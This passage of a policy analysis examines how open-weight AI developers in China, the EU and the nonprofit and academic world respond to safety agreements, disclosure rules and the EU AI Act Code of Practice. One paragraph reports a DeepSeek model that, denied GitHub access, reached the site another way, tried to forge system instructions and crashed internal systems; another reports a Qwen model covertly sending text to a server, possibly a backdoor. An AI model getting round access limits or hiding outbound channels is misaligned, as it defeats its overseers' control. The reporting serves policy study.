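At the Wuzhen conference, a DeepSeek researcher acknowledged that open source could amplify AI's safety problems and said that the company was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' abilities. He added that open and closed models all carry security risks. This is a change of tone for a company whose founder once ruled out closed models. However, the researcher was speaking on a panel, and his comments didn't specify what DeepSeek would restrict or how, or commit the company to any restrictions. DeepSeek could filter its training data and still publish everything, but Moonshot's experience suggests that this would do little against hacking. Withholding the most capable version would achieve more but would be a much larger concession.

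### What the public does not hear about

Chinese law requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville points out that American federal law has no general requirement for public disclosure either. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily disclosed several incidents, and Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did. He thinks public disclosure by a company or its victim is less reliable in China, where both may report only to officials.

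Technical papers are therefore one of the few sources of information. DeepSeek has been the most forthcoming. It reported that a model it had denied access to GitHub reached the site another way, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down some of DeepSeek's internal systems. Moonshot wrote that early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training. None of the papers describes a model breaking out of a properly secured test environment or harming another company. That is mildly reassuring, but companies choose what to publish and could leave out their worst cases.

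Outsiders can fill some of the gaps because the weights are public. Cohere Labs, a research group, found that a recent Qwen model running offline tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Security companies reproduced the finding and concluded that it was probably an accident of training, although they could not rule out a deliberate back door. Outsiders would probably not have found such a rare fault in a closed model. But people who download a model can examine only the finished weights, not how the developer trained it.

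Zhipu's experience shows that a company may lose the option of telling the public. It built an online ledger of the security flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said the list contained only flaws that were already public. The ledger later disappeared from Zhipu's website, where the company now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Chinese rules govern how companies disclose such flaws, so a Chinese signatory that promised to warn foreign developers about a dangerous ability might need official permission to keep that promise. The Seoul text partly allows for this, since a company can withhold details from the public if it informs its home government. But the other signatories would then depend on that government to pass on the warning.

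### Choice or permission

Some of these companies could have joined international agreements and chose not to. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all signed at or after Seoul, so the Chinese government evidently does not forbid it. DeepSeek and Alibaba accepted similar duties on testing and transparency at home, which suggests that they did not object to making commitments in general. They have not had to explain their decision, but perhaps they saw little benefit in signing a document organised by the British and South Korean governments, or disliked the clause about not deploying a model. Missing the Seoul deadline had little effect on Zhipu, so DeepSeek's absence may also matter less than it appears to.

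On the other reading, company signatures matter less because the government could bind all the developers at once. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after a major AI conference in Shanghai, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance requirement rather than a research priority. If so, they will test for biological or hacking ability when officials require it. A single order could cover DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, whether or not they had signed a voluntary pledge. American negotiators cannot offer anything comparable because the accord of September 2026 depends on each company's consent.

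The second reading explains disclosure better, because Zhipu cannot publish its findings as it likes. It also better explains a possible ban on publishing some weights, which a company committed to openness would probably accept only if its government insisted. But it can lead people to assume that Beijing shares foreign safety researchers' goals. Most enforcement so far has concerned forbidden content and unfiled services, and officials have promoted open weights even as the models have become better at hacking.

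The leadership's concerns appear to be widening. At the 2026 World AI Conference, President Xi Jinping spoke of AI escaping control, his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. DigiChina cautions that this does not show he shares foreign researchers' worries about how models might go wrong. On 30 September, Zeng Yi, who directs a safety institute under Beijing's city government, argued in a Central Party School newspaper that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until they could guarantee control of it. His article introduced many officials to ideas that had been familiar abroad for years. Neither Xi nor Zeng proposed a rule about publishing weights.

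Negotiators could seek agreements with both the companies and the Chinese government. Companies can already agree to give notice and run tests, because their domestic commitments don't conflict with this. An outside tester could examine an unreleased model on the developer's machines in China, which might avoid the need for approval to send it abroad. A promise to withhold weights indefinitely would be much more reliable if the government backed it, because Beijing could stop a company from releasing them when a rival published a better model.

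### Whether the US–China dialogue covers open weights

After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's own statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. It is unclear from either name whether open weights are on the agenda.

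The incident channel could still be useful for open-weight models. If criminals used an altered copy of GLM-5.3 to attack hospitals in both countries, each government would benefit from quickly learning which version they had used and how. Chinese officials might already have Zhipu's test results, and American officials might have evidence from the victims. But the governments would use the channel only after the weights were public.

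The dialogue would affect releases only if it produced something that applied earlier, such as a shared test for biological ability or a list of abilities that neither country would allow in the models its companies publish. Both governments have recently moved away from that. American officials exempted open-weight models from their voluntary tests in August, and Li praised open source in Wuzhen less than six weeks after the dialogue was announced. Hacking would be an especially difficult place to start because each government may want hacking abilities for its own security services. An agreement on biological weapons looks more promising, as Amodei has argued, and it could leave the great majority of open models unaffected.

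## How open-weight developers responded to the EU Code of Practice

In July 2025, the European Union offered open and closed developers the same voluntary Code of Practice as a way to comply with its AI Act. A developer that refuses to sign the Code still has to meet its legal duties under the Act.

### What the Act waives for open models

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the AI Act exempts providers of open general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from informing businesses that build on the model. Every provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights, with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and pass on the model.

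Some open-weight models probably don't qualify for the waiver. DeepSeek's MIT licence gives users all the freedoms the waiver requires, but Mistral Large 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open are more doubtful because their licences restrict some commercial uses. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* says the provider must also not monetise the model, although under a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, uploading it to an open repository does not count as monetisation.

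The waiver ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Publishing a model makes it more transparent, which is some reason to waive transparency paperwork, but it doesn't prevent people from misusing a dangerous model. *Article 55* therefore also requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, even if their models are openly licensed.

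Training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Many large models use a fraction of their weights for each token, and the usual estimate of training compute, six operations per weight per token, counts only those weights. A trillion-weight model that uses 40 billion weights per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6×10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights, exceeded the threshold almost fourfold. A newer model below the threshold could be much better at hacking than Llama and still keep the waiver until the Commission designated it. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

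### What the Code requires before release

The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign can show compliance by following the Code, while others must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has few special rules for open-weight models, which it describes as models whose parameters are "publicly available for download". But several of its general rules are more demanding for a developer that publishes weights.

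The Code requires testers to draw out at least as much capability from a model as likely misusers could, and it suggests fine-tuning as one method. Because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are published, this comes close to requiring a worst-case fine-tuning test. The developer must also test its safeguards against "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking", so reporting how often the unmodified model refuses harmful requests would not be enough. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

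Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model unless the developer searches early and can't find anyone qualified, or the model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have completed the same assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also have the reference model's weights and enough other information to assess it fully. A rival's open-weight model could therefore qualify if the developer had that other information, but a rival's closed model hardly ever could.

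This comparison is a strict form of marginal risk. The new model must not score higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, except by a negligible margin or a minor increase that adds no material risk. Developers therefore can't use the comparison to raise the accepted level of danger five points at a time, as in the earlier example.

Before release, the developer must define measurable levels of risk, decide which are acceptable and add a safety margin. The margin must allow for people removing safeguards and for abilities that improve after the assessment, so it should be larger for models with published weights. If the risk is too high, the developer must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". As under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own limits, but signatories of the Code must also justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission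 that supervises general-purpose models.

The Code requires safeguards to suit the developer's "release and distribution strategy". One example is "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". Mistral's hosted preview of Large 4 fits that description, although Mistral also had a commercial reason to let customers try the model first.

Signatories don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, but they must send it a report on the model by the release date. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days later. The developer must first send an interim report explaining why it decided to release the model. With open weights, people may have been copying the model for three weeks before the full report reveals a serious mistake.

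### What continues after release

Signatories must protect a model from theft "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". This duty does not apply to a model less capable than one people can already download. The exemption mostly benefits closed developers, because each improvement in the best open-weight model lets them stop protecting more of their older models. Ending protection is sensible if the older model is weaker at everything, but the exemption does not specify whether developers should compare overall capability or each dangerous ability.

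Under the Code, monitoring continues after a model is published, and a developer that runs its own service must monitor the model there. The Code also suggests methods that don't require access to users' conversations, such as rewarding people who report flaws, collecting reports of licence breaches, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. A developer could find a popular uncensored copy of its model this way, but probably wouldn't find a criminal using one privately.

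The Code also requires developers to give outside evaluators continued access to the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe. Publishing the weights provides this access, but evaluators must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Few developers would want to publish a version trained to follow every instruction, so most would have to give evaluators separate, controlled access.

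A signatory must report a serious incident within a set number of days after learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

If an attacker uses an altered copy of an open-weight model to break into a hospital network, the developer may hear of the attack only months later, from the police or a newspaper. It could then meet its obligation by reporting on time. The Code calls for an analysis of what users typed and how safeguards failed, but lets companies record that they don't yet have this information. The AI Office could therefore receive a report that adds almost nothing to what it already knew.

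### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole text, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories in August 2025.

| Developer | Home | Position in September 2026 | Publishes the weights of its best general model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | Signed | Yes |
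| Google, OpenAI | United States | Signed | No |
| xAI | United States | Signed the safety chapter only | No |
| Meta | United States | Refused | No, since April 2026 |
| Nvidia | United States | Not on the list | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot | China | Not on the list | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | Not on the list | No |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, when it was still publishing the weights of its leading models. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said it supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Neither company's main complaint was that open-weight developers could not comply.

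Mistral had commercial reasons to sign. Customers who want independence from American suppliers are likely to value a company that accepts European rules, and signing reduces the paperwork needed to prove compliance.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise developers that broke the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore owe €3 billion, while one with a turnover of €100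 million could owe €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market, the last of which is an awkward topic for an open-weight developer.

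The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These could well include open-weight developers, since the open-source waiver doesn't exempt them from publishing a summary. The Commission has not publicly named the companies that received safety requests, though its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that some make the most advanced models. Mondaq does not name any open-weight developer that the AI Office contacted. The requests are a preliminary step and don't imply that a company broke the law.

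The AI Office may struggle to do much more at once. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also faces political pressure both to act and to hold back. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a letter from researchers and campaigners urging the Commission to use its powers early. It also reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law. A penalty against Meta would probably provoke a similar reaction.

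### What the Commission could order once weights are public

The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes the Commission's power to request that a provider reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. None of these measures is specific to closed models. If Mistral published a dangerous model, the Commission could ask it to remove the download page, stop offering the model on its own service and publish a safer version. Mistral could take these steps within days, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

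The power applies to providers, so a request to Mistral would not oblige Hugging Face or a private user to delete anything. It would apply to a downstream modifier only if they changed the model enough to become a provider. The Commission could fine Mistral for breaking the rules before publication, but a fine would do more to deter the next dangerous release than to contain the current one.

The Commission may do better to obtain promises about future models. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. For instance, a developer that had published a dangerous model might promise to give the AI Office access to its next model for 60 days before releasing the weights. It is unclear whether the Commission could accept a promise about a model that doesn't exist yet, but this would give it something close to the pre-release conditions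 that the Code lacks.

The Commission could also act before publication. Developers must notify it about models with systemic risk, and Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Code does not make developers wait for the result, so the Commission would have to find the danger and intervene quickly.

### Why the developers split

Home jurisdiction explains part of the pattern. European developers such as Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs signed the Code, and the four Chinese companies in the table did not. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, so it does not object to all foreign safety agreements. But the Code requires much more, including unredacted risk reports to a foreign regulator, and Chinese rules on disclosing security flaws might make those reports harder to provide. Jurisdiction does not explain why the American companies responded differently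 from one another.

Companies that do a lot of business in Europe have more to lose from a dispute with the Commission, which may be why Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta has a large European business too, but it may have judged that signing would increase its legal exposure by turning the Act's broad duties into detailed promises that officials could check. This would fit Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty. DeepSeek has less reason to fear a fine if it has few assets in Europe to collect it from.

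Model size matters mainly for smaller developers. The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so a small developer like Pleias, a French company that publishes its models, can sign the whole Code without changing how it releases them. Its signature is weak evidence of whether a frontier developer would accept the same terms. Size can't explain Meta's refusal, because Google signed the Code and also makes models large enough to fall under the chapter.

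A principled commitment to openness is the weakest explanation for which developers signed the Code. Mistral signed even though it publishes its flagship model. Alibaba did not sign, although it keeps its best model closed, and Meta stayed out even after it launched Muse Spark without weights. xAI signed only the chapter that can stop a company from releasing a model. Meta could have done the same if copyright had been its only objection.

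Mistral's signature is therefore the best evidence that a company dependent on open weights can accept these terms, though it is weaker evidence that the company would obey them if that required a large sacrifice. Mistral restricts a specialised variant of Large 4 to selected partners, which is consistent with the Code's advice on limiting access, but it has not publicly reported that the Code stopped it from releasing a flagship model.

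## Nonprofit, academic and state-funded developers

Charities, universities and state research institutes also publish weights, but most of them sell little or nothing, and publishing is often why they exist. Agreements written for companies therefore provide fewer benefits to them and fewer ways to put pressure on them. Mistral, by contrast, had customers to reassure when it signed the EU's Code.

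### Why company pledges fit badly

A promise to restrict a product has an effect only if the developer runs one. The organisation Current AI built a chatbot on Apertus, Switzerland's public model. Petersen explains in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* that EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, neither operated the chatbot nor managed its user data. EPFL could promise to block suspicious users, but the chatbot's users would have no EPFL account to block. There are partial exceptions. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), announced a hosted version of Apertus for academic users, and MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, offers its newest model through companies such as AWS.

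Many of these developers also do not belong to industry bodies. A university whose models are less capable than the leading ones does not qualify for the Frontier Model Forum, so it does not receive the warnings that members share with each other.

The missions of nonprofit, academic and state-funded developers make it harder for them to withhold a model. In its November 2026 announcement of new research models, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) writes that "we're not here to make profits" but to spread the benefits of AI. A funding agreement can have a similar effect. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science, and withholding the weights would defeat that purpose.

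### Five developers

Of the five developers below, only the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) signed the Seoul commitments. METR's list of all twenty signatories in 2025 does not include the other four.

| Developer | Main funding | Recent language models | Safety policy | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, United States | Philanthropy and research grants | Olmo 3.1, up to 32 billion weights; Olmicro, up to 2.7 billion | Guidelines on responsible use | No |
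| EleutherAI, United States | Donations and grants | Pythia; the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, 6.9 billion | Research on safeguards, but no known release thresholds | No |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Public universities and a public supercomputer | Apertus 1.5, up to 70 billion | A charter of values and filtered training data | No |
| TII, United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi's government | Falcon-H1, up to 34 billion | Promised a safety framework; none by METR's 2025 list | Yes |
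| MBZUAI, United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi's government | K2 Horizon, up to 375 billion | No dangerous-ability tests in its launch announcement | No |

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2, whose *Olmo 3* (2025) describes publishing the whole "model flow" so that people can trace a finished model back to its training data. Artificial Analysis scores openness from 0 to 100, and Olmo, Apertus and some of MBZUAI's K2 models share the top score of 89. They lose points only for the licence terms on their data. Among company models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL comes close at 83, while OpenAI's o3 scores 6.

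EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers who met online. Its best-known work is Pythia, a 2023 family of models in several sizes, all trained the same way. According to *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026), researchers have used copies saved during Pythia's training to study how models memorise text and gain new abilities.

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, develop Apertus with CSCS. They publish its weights, data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. The model's charter sets out the values it should follow, and The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* traces the charter's principles to the Swiss constitution. The team also filtered out toxic content, copyrighted material and personal data. These policies mostly concern privacy, copyright and how the model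 behaves. They set no level of hacking or biological ability at which the universities would withhold the weights.

TII, which makes the Falcon models, signed an international pledge at Seoul. The UK government introduced it there as one of sixteen "AI tech companies", although it is a state research institute. Its signature shows that such an institute can join an international pledge. Signing has had little practical effect so far, partly because TII was late with its framework and partly because the pledge covers only frontier models.

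MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) released K2 Horizon, a set of six models, in September 2026. Eric Xing, the institute's founder and the university's president, wanted to show regulators that openness and good performance are compatible, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. MBZUAI (2026) announced that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methods. But according to the model card for the largest one, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints will be released later. The card lists many test scores but none for dangerous abilities.

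MBZUAI is indirectly linked to the Seoul pledge through the Abu Dhabi company G42, which signed it and has published a safety framework. The two jointly announced an earlier model, K2 Think V2, according to Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2*. If G42 applied its framework to every model it helped release, the pledge would cover part of MBZUAI's work without the university having to sign.

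### How far they trail the best open-weight model

K2 Horizon is by far the strongest of these models but well behind the commercial leaders. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave its largest version 18 on a general index of ability, compared with 46 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, scored 20. All twelve entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* came from companies.

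K2 Horizon is closer to GLM-5.2 in MBZUAI's own figures, scoring 70.2 to GLM-5.2's 77.9 on a test of command-line work. Hacking requires similar skills, and GLM-5.2 was not far behind the best closed models on short hacking tasks. A low overall score is therefore not enough reason to skip testing K2 Horizon's hacking ability.

Federico Magnolfi, whose company uses Apertus, estimated in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the first version was around two years behind the best American models at launch. Version 1.5 narrowed the gap but still lags on tasks that require several independent steps.

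The Apertus team trained the first 70-billion-weight version on 15 trillion tokens and added two trillion for version 1.5, according to the model card, *Apertus 1.5*. Assuming six operations per weight for each token, the training took about 7.1×10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. By the same rule, each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2.3×10²² operations, roughly 1/300 of the Apertus total.

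The difference in computing doesn't fully explain the difference in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, Apertus uses all 70 billion, and K2 Horizon uses 23 billion. If all three had trained on 17 trillion tokens, Kimi would have needed only about one and a half times as much computing as Apertus, and K2 Horizon about a third as much. Data and later training evidently matter a great deal too. A threshold based on computing alone could therefore cover Apertus before K2 Horizon, although K2 Horizon is probably more capable.

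For now, these developers have almost no effect on when a dangerous ability becomes available to download, because a company will usually have released a model with that ability first. An agreement could leave them out in 2026 without losing much. But the exemption should depend on how capable their models are, not on their status as charities or universities. Otherwise a company could publish its best model through a friendly nonprofit, or a government could do the same through a university.

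### What could bring them closer

A large grant of public computing could change this situation fastest. Apertus 2.0 is already training on thousands of chips in Lugano and will be the largest model the Swiss supercomputer can train, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. The team plans to release it in 2027 with an emphasis on programming, mathematics and acting as an agent, which are useful skills that also make a model better at hacking.

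CSCS used up to 4,096 chips to train the first Apertus. Assuming each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that many chips could perform roughly 1.3×10²⁵ operations in 90 days of training. That would be nearly twice the total for Apertus 1.5 and above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Cheaper training would help every public developer. Suppose a university can afford an eighth of the computing that went into today's best open-weight model. If the computing needed for a given ability halves each year, the university can match that model in three years. Companies will have better models by then, so the university's release may add little risk. However, its model would still have any dangerous abilities that today's best one has, so an agreement with fixed thresholds would have to cover it.

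A university can also start from a company's weights. AI Singapore, for example, adapted Apertus and other models to Southeast Asian languages. A group that adapted Kimi K3.1 Pro would have a near-frontier model without needing a supercomputer but, like any downstream modifier, would need to retest it.

Full openness also limits these developers. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that truly open developers are unlikely to be able to use some data, which makes their models weaker. Public computing capacity is scarce too. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's, and its community lead acknowledges that people disagree about this use.

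### What published training data adds

These models come with their training data, so outsiders can learn things about them that weights alone don't reveal. If an ordinary open-weight model answers a question about pathogens badly, researchers can't easily tell whether its developer filtered out the relevant documents or the model failed to learn them. If they have the training data, they can search it for those documents.

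Testers could also check a developer's claims about filtering, such as Moonshot's for Kimi K3.1 Pro, by looking for material the filter missed. They could choose code that was not in the model's training data, which would avoid the memorisation that complicated Irregular's results for GLM-5.3.

Ai2's Olmicro models come with intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved throughout training. Researchers can run controlled experiments by continuing from any checkpoint with a different recipe. For example, they could take a half-trained model, train one copy with certain biology documents and another without, and attribute any difference between the two to those documents. The largest Olmicro model has only 2.7 billion weights, so the result might not hold for a model a thousand times larger, though a safeguard that fails even on a small model is a poor candidate for a large one.

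Publishing everything creates two problems for a pre-release condition. First, a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model and have had no refusal training, so delaying only the final weights achieves little if the checkpoints are already public. Second, publishing the documents that the developer's filter removed gives attackers a set of dangerous training material that they might otherwise struggle to find. Developers could instead publish the data that passed the filter and a description of the filter, and show the removed documents only to vetted researchers.

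Withholding only the weights would still have some value. The 90-day run above takes about 8.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, rebuilding the model from published data and code would cost nearly $18 million and require a skilled team, whereas downloading open weights would be free.

### Means that reach them

Funders and computing centres can influence these models before training starts. The first Apertus report, *Apertus* (2025), acknowledges a computing grant from CSCS. Such a grant could require a worst-case fine-tuning test and a delayed release if the model exceeded an agreed threshold. It could also reserve computing for the test, which few universities could otherwise afford. At $2 per GPU-hour, matching the $1 million budget of OpenAI's hypothetical attacker would take about 6 per cent of the computing used in the 90-day training run.

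The funder could enforce the condition by refusing the next grant. The Apertus team plans another improved version for late 2027 and will presumably need the same machine again. Refusing a grant would work less well with EleutherAI, whose small models need few chips.

No publicly known grant or computing allocation appears yet to make a model's publication depend on a test for dangerous abilities. One obstacle is that the funder often wants the model published. CSCS co-developed Apertus, and the UAE's leaders want the country to be a global centre for AI. An outside tester would therefore have to judge the results, as in agreements with companies.

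Universities could add their own review of model releases. Research ethics committees usually consider harm to study participants, which would not include harm caused by strangers who later misuse a model. A separate committee could review releases, but its members would need some independence. At MBZUAI, they would work for a president who also founded the institute that makes the models.

Publication norms currently take effect too late. The Apertus team published its first weights in September 2025, and news that a leading conference had accepted the team's paper came the following April, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. If reviewers had found a dangerous ability, they could have rejected the paper but not recalled the model. Conferences could announce in advance that they will refuse papers on near-frontier models whose developers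 published the weights before testing the models. Developers could also agree on a norm among themselves, perhaps at a meeting like the summit for builders of open-source language models that the Swiss AI Initiative reported on in September 2026.

Law is the only means of influence that has visibly shaped one of these models. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the developers took account of Swiss data-protection and copyright law and the EU's transparency rules. They removed personal data before training and excluded websites that had opted out, including those that did so after the developers had collected their text. These rules influenced a developer with almost nothing to sell, but they did not require it to look for dangerous capabilities. If training Apertus 2.0 takes more than 10²⁵ operations and the Swiss team offers the model in the EU, the team would probably lose the EU AI Act's exemption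 for open models and have to meet its systemic-risk duties.
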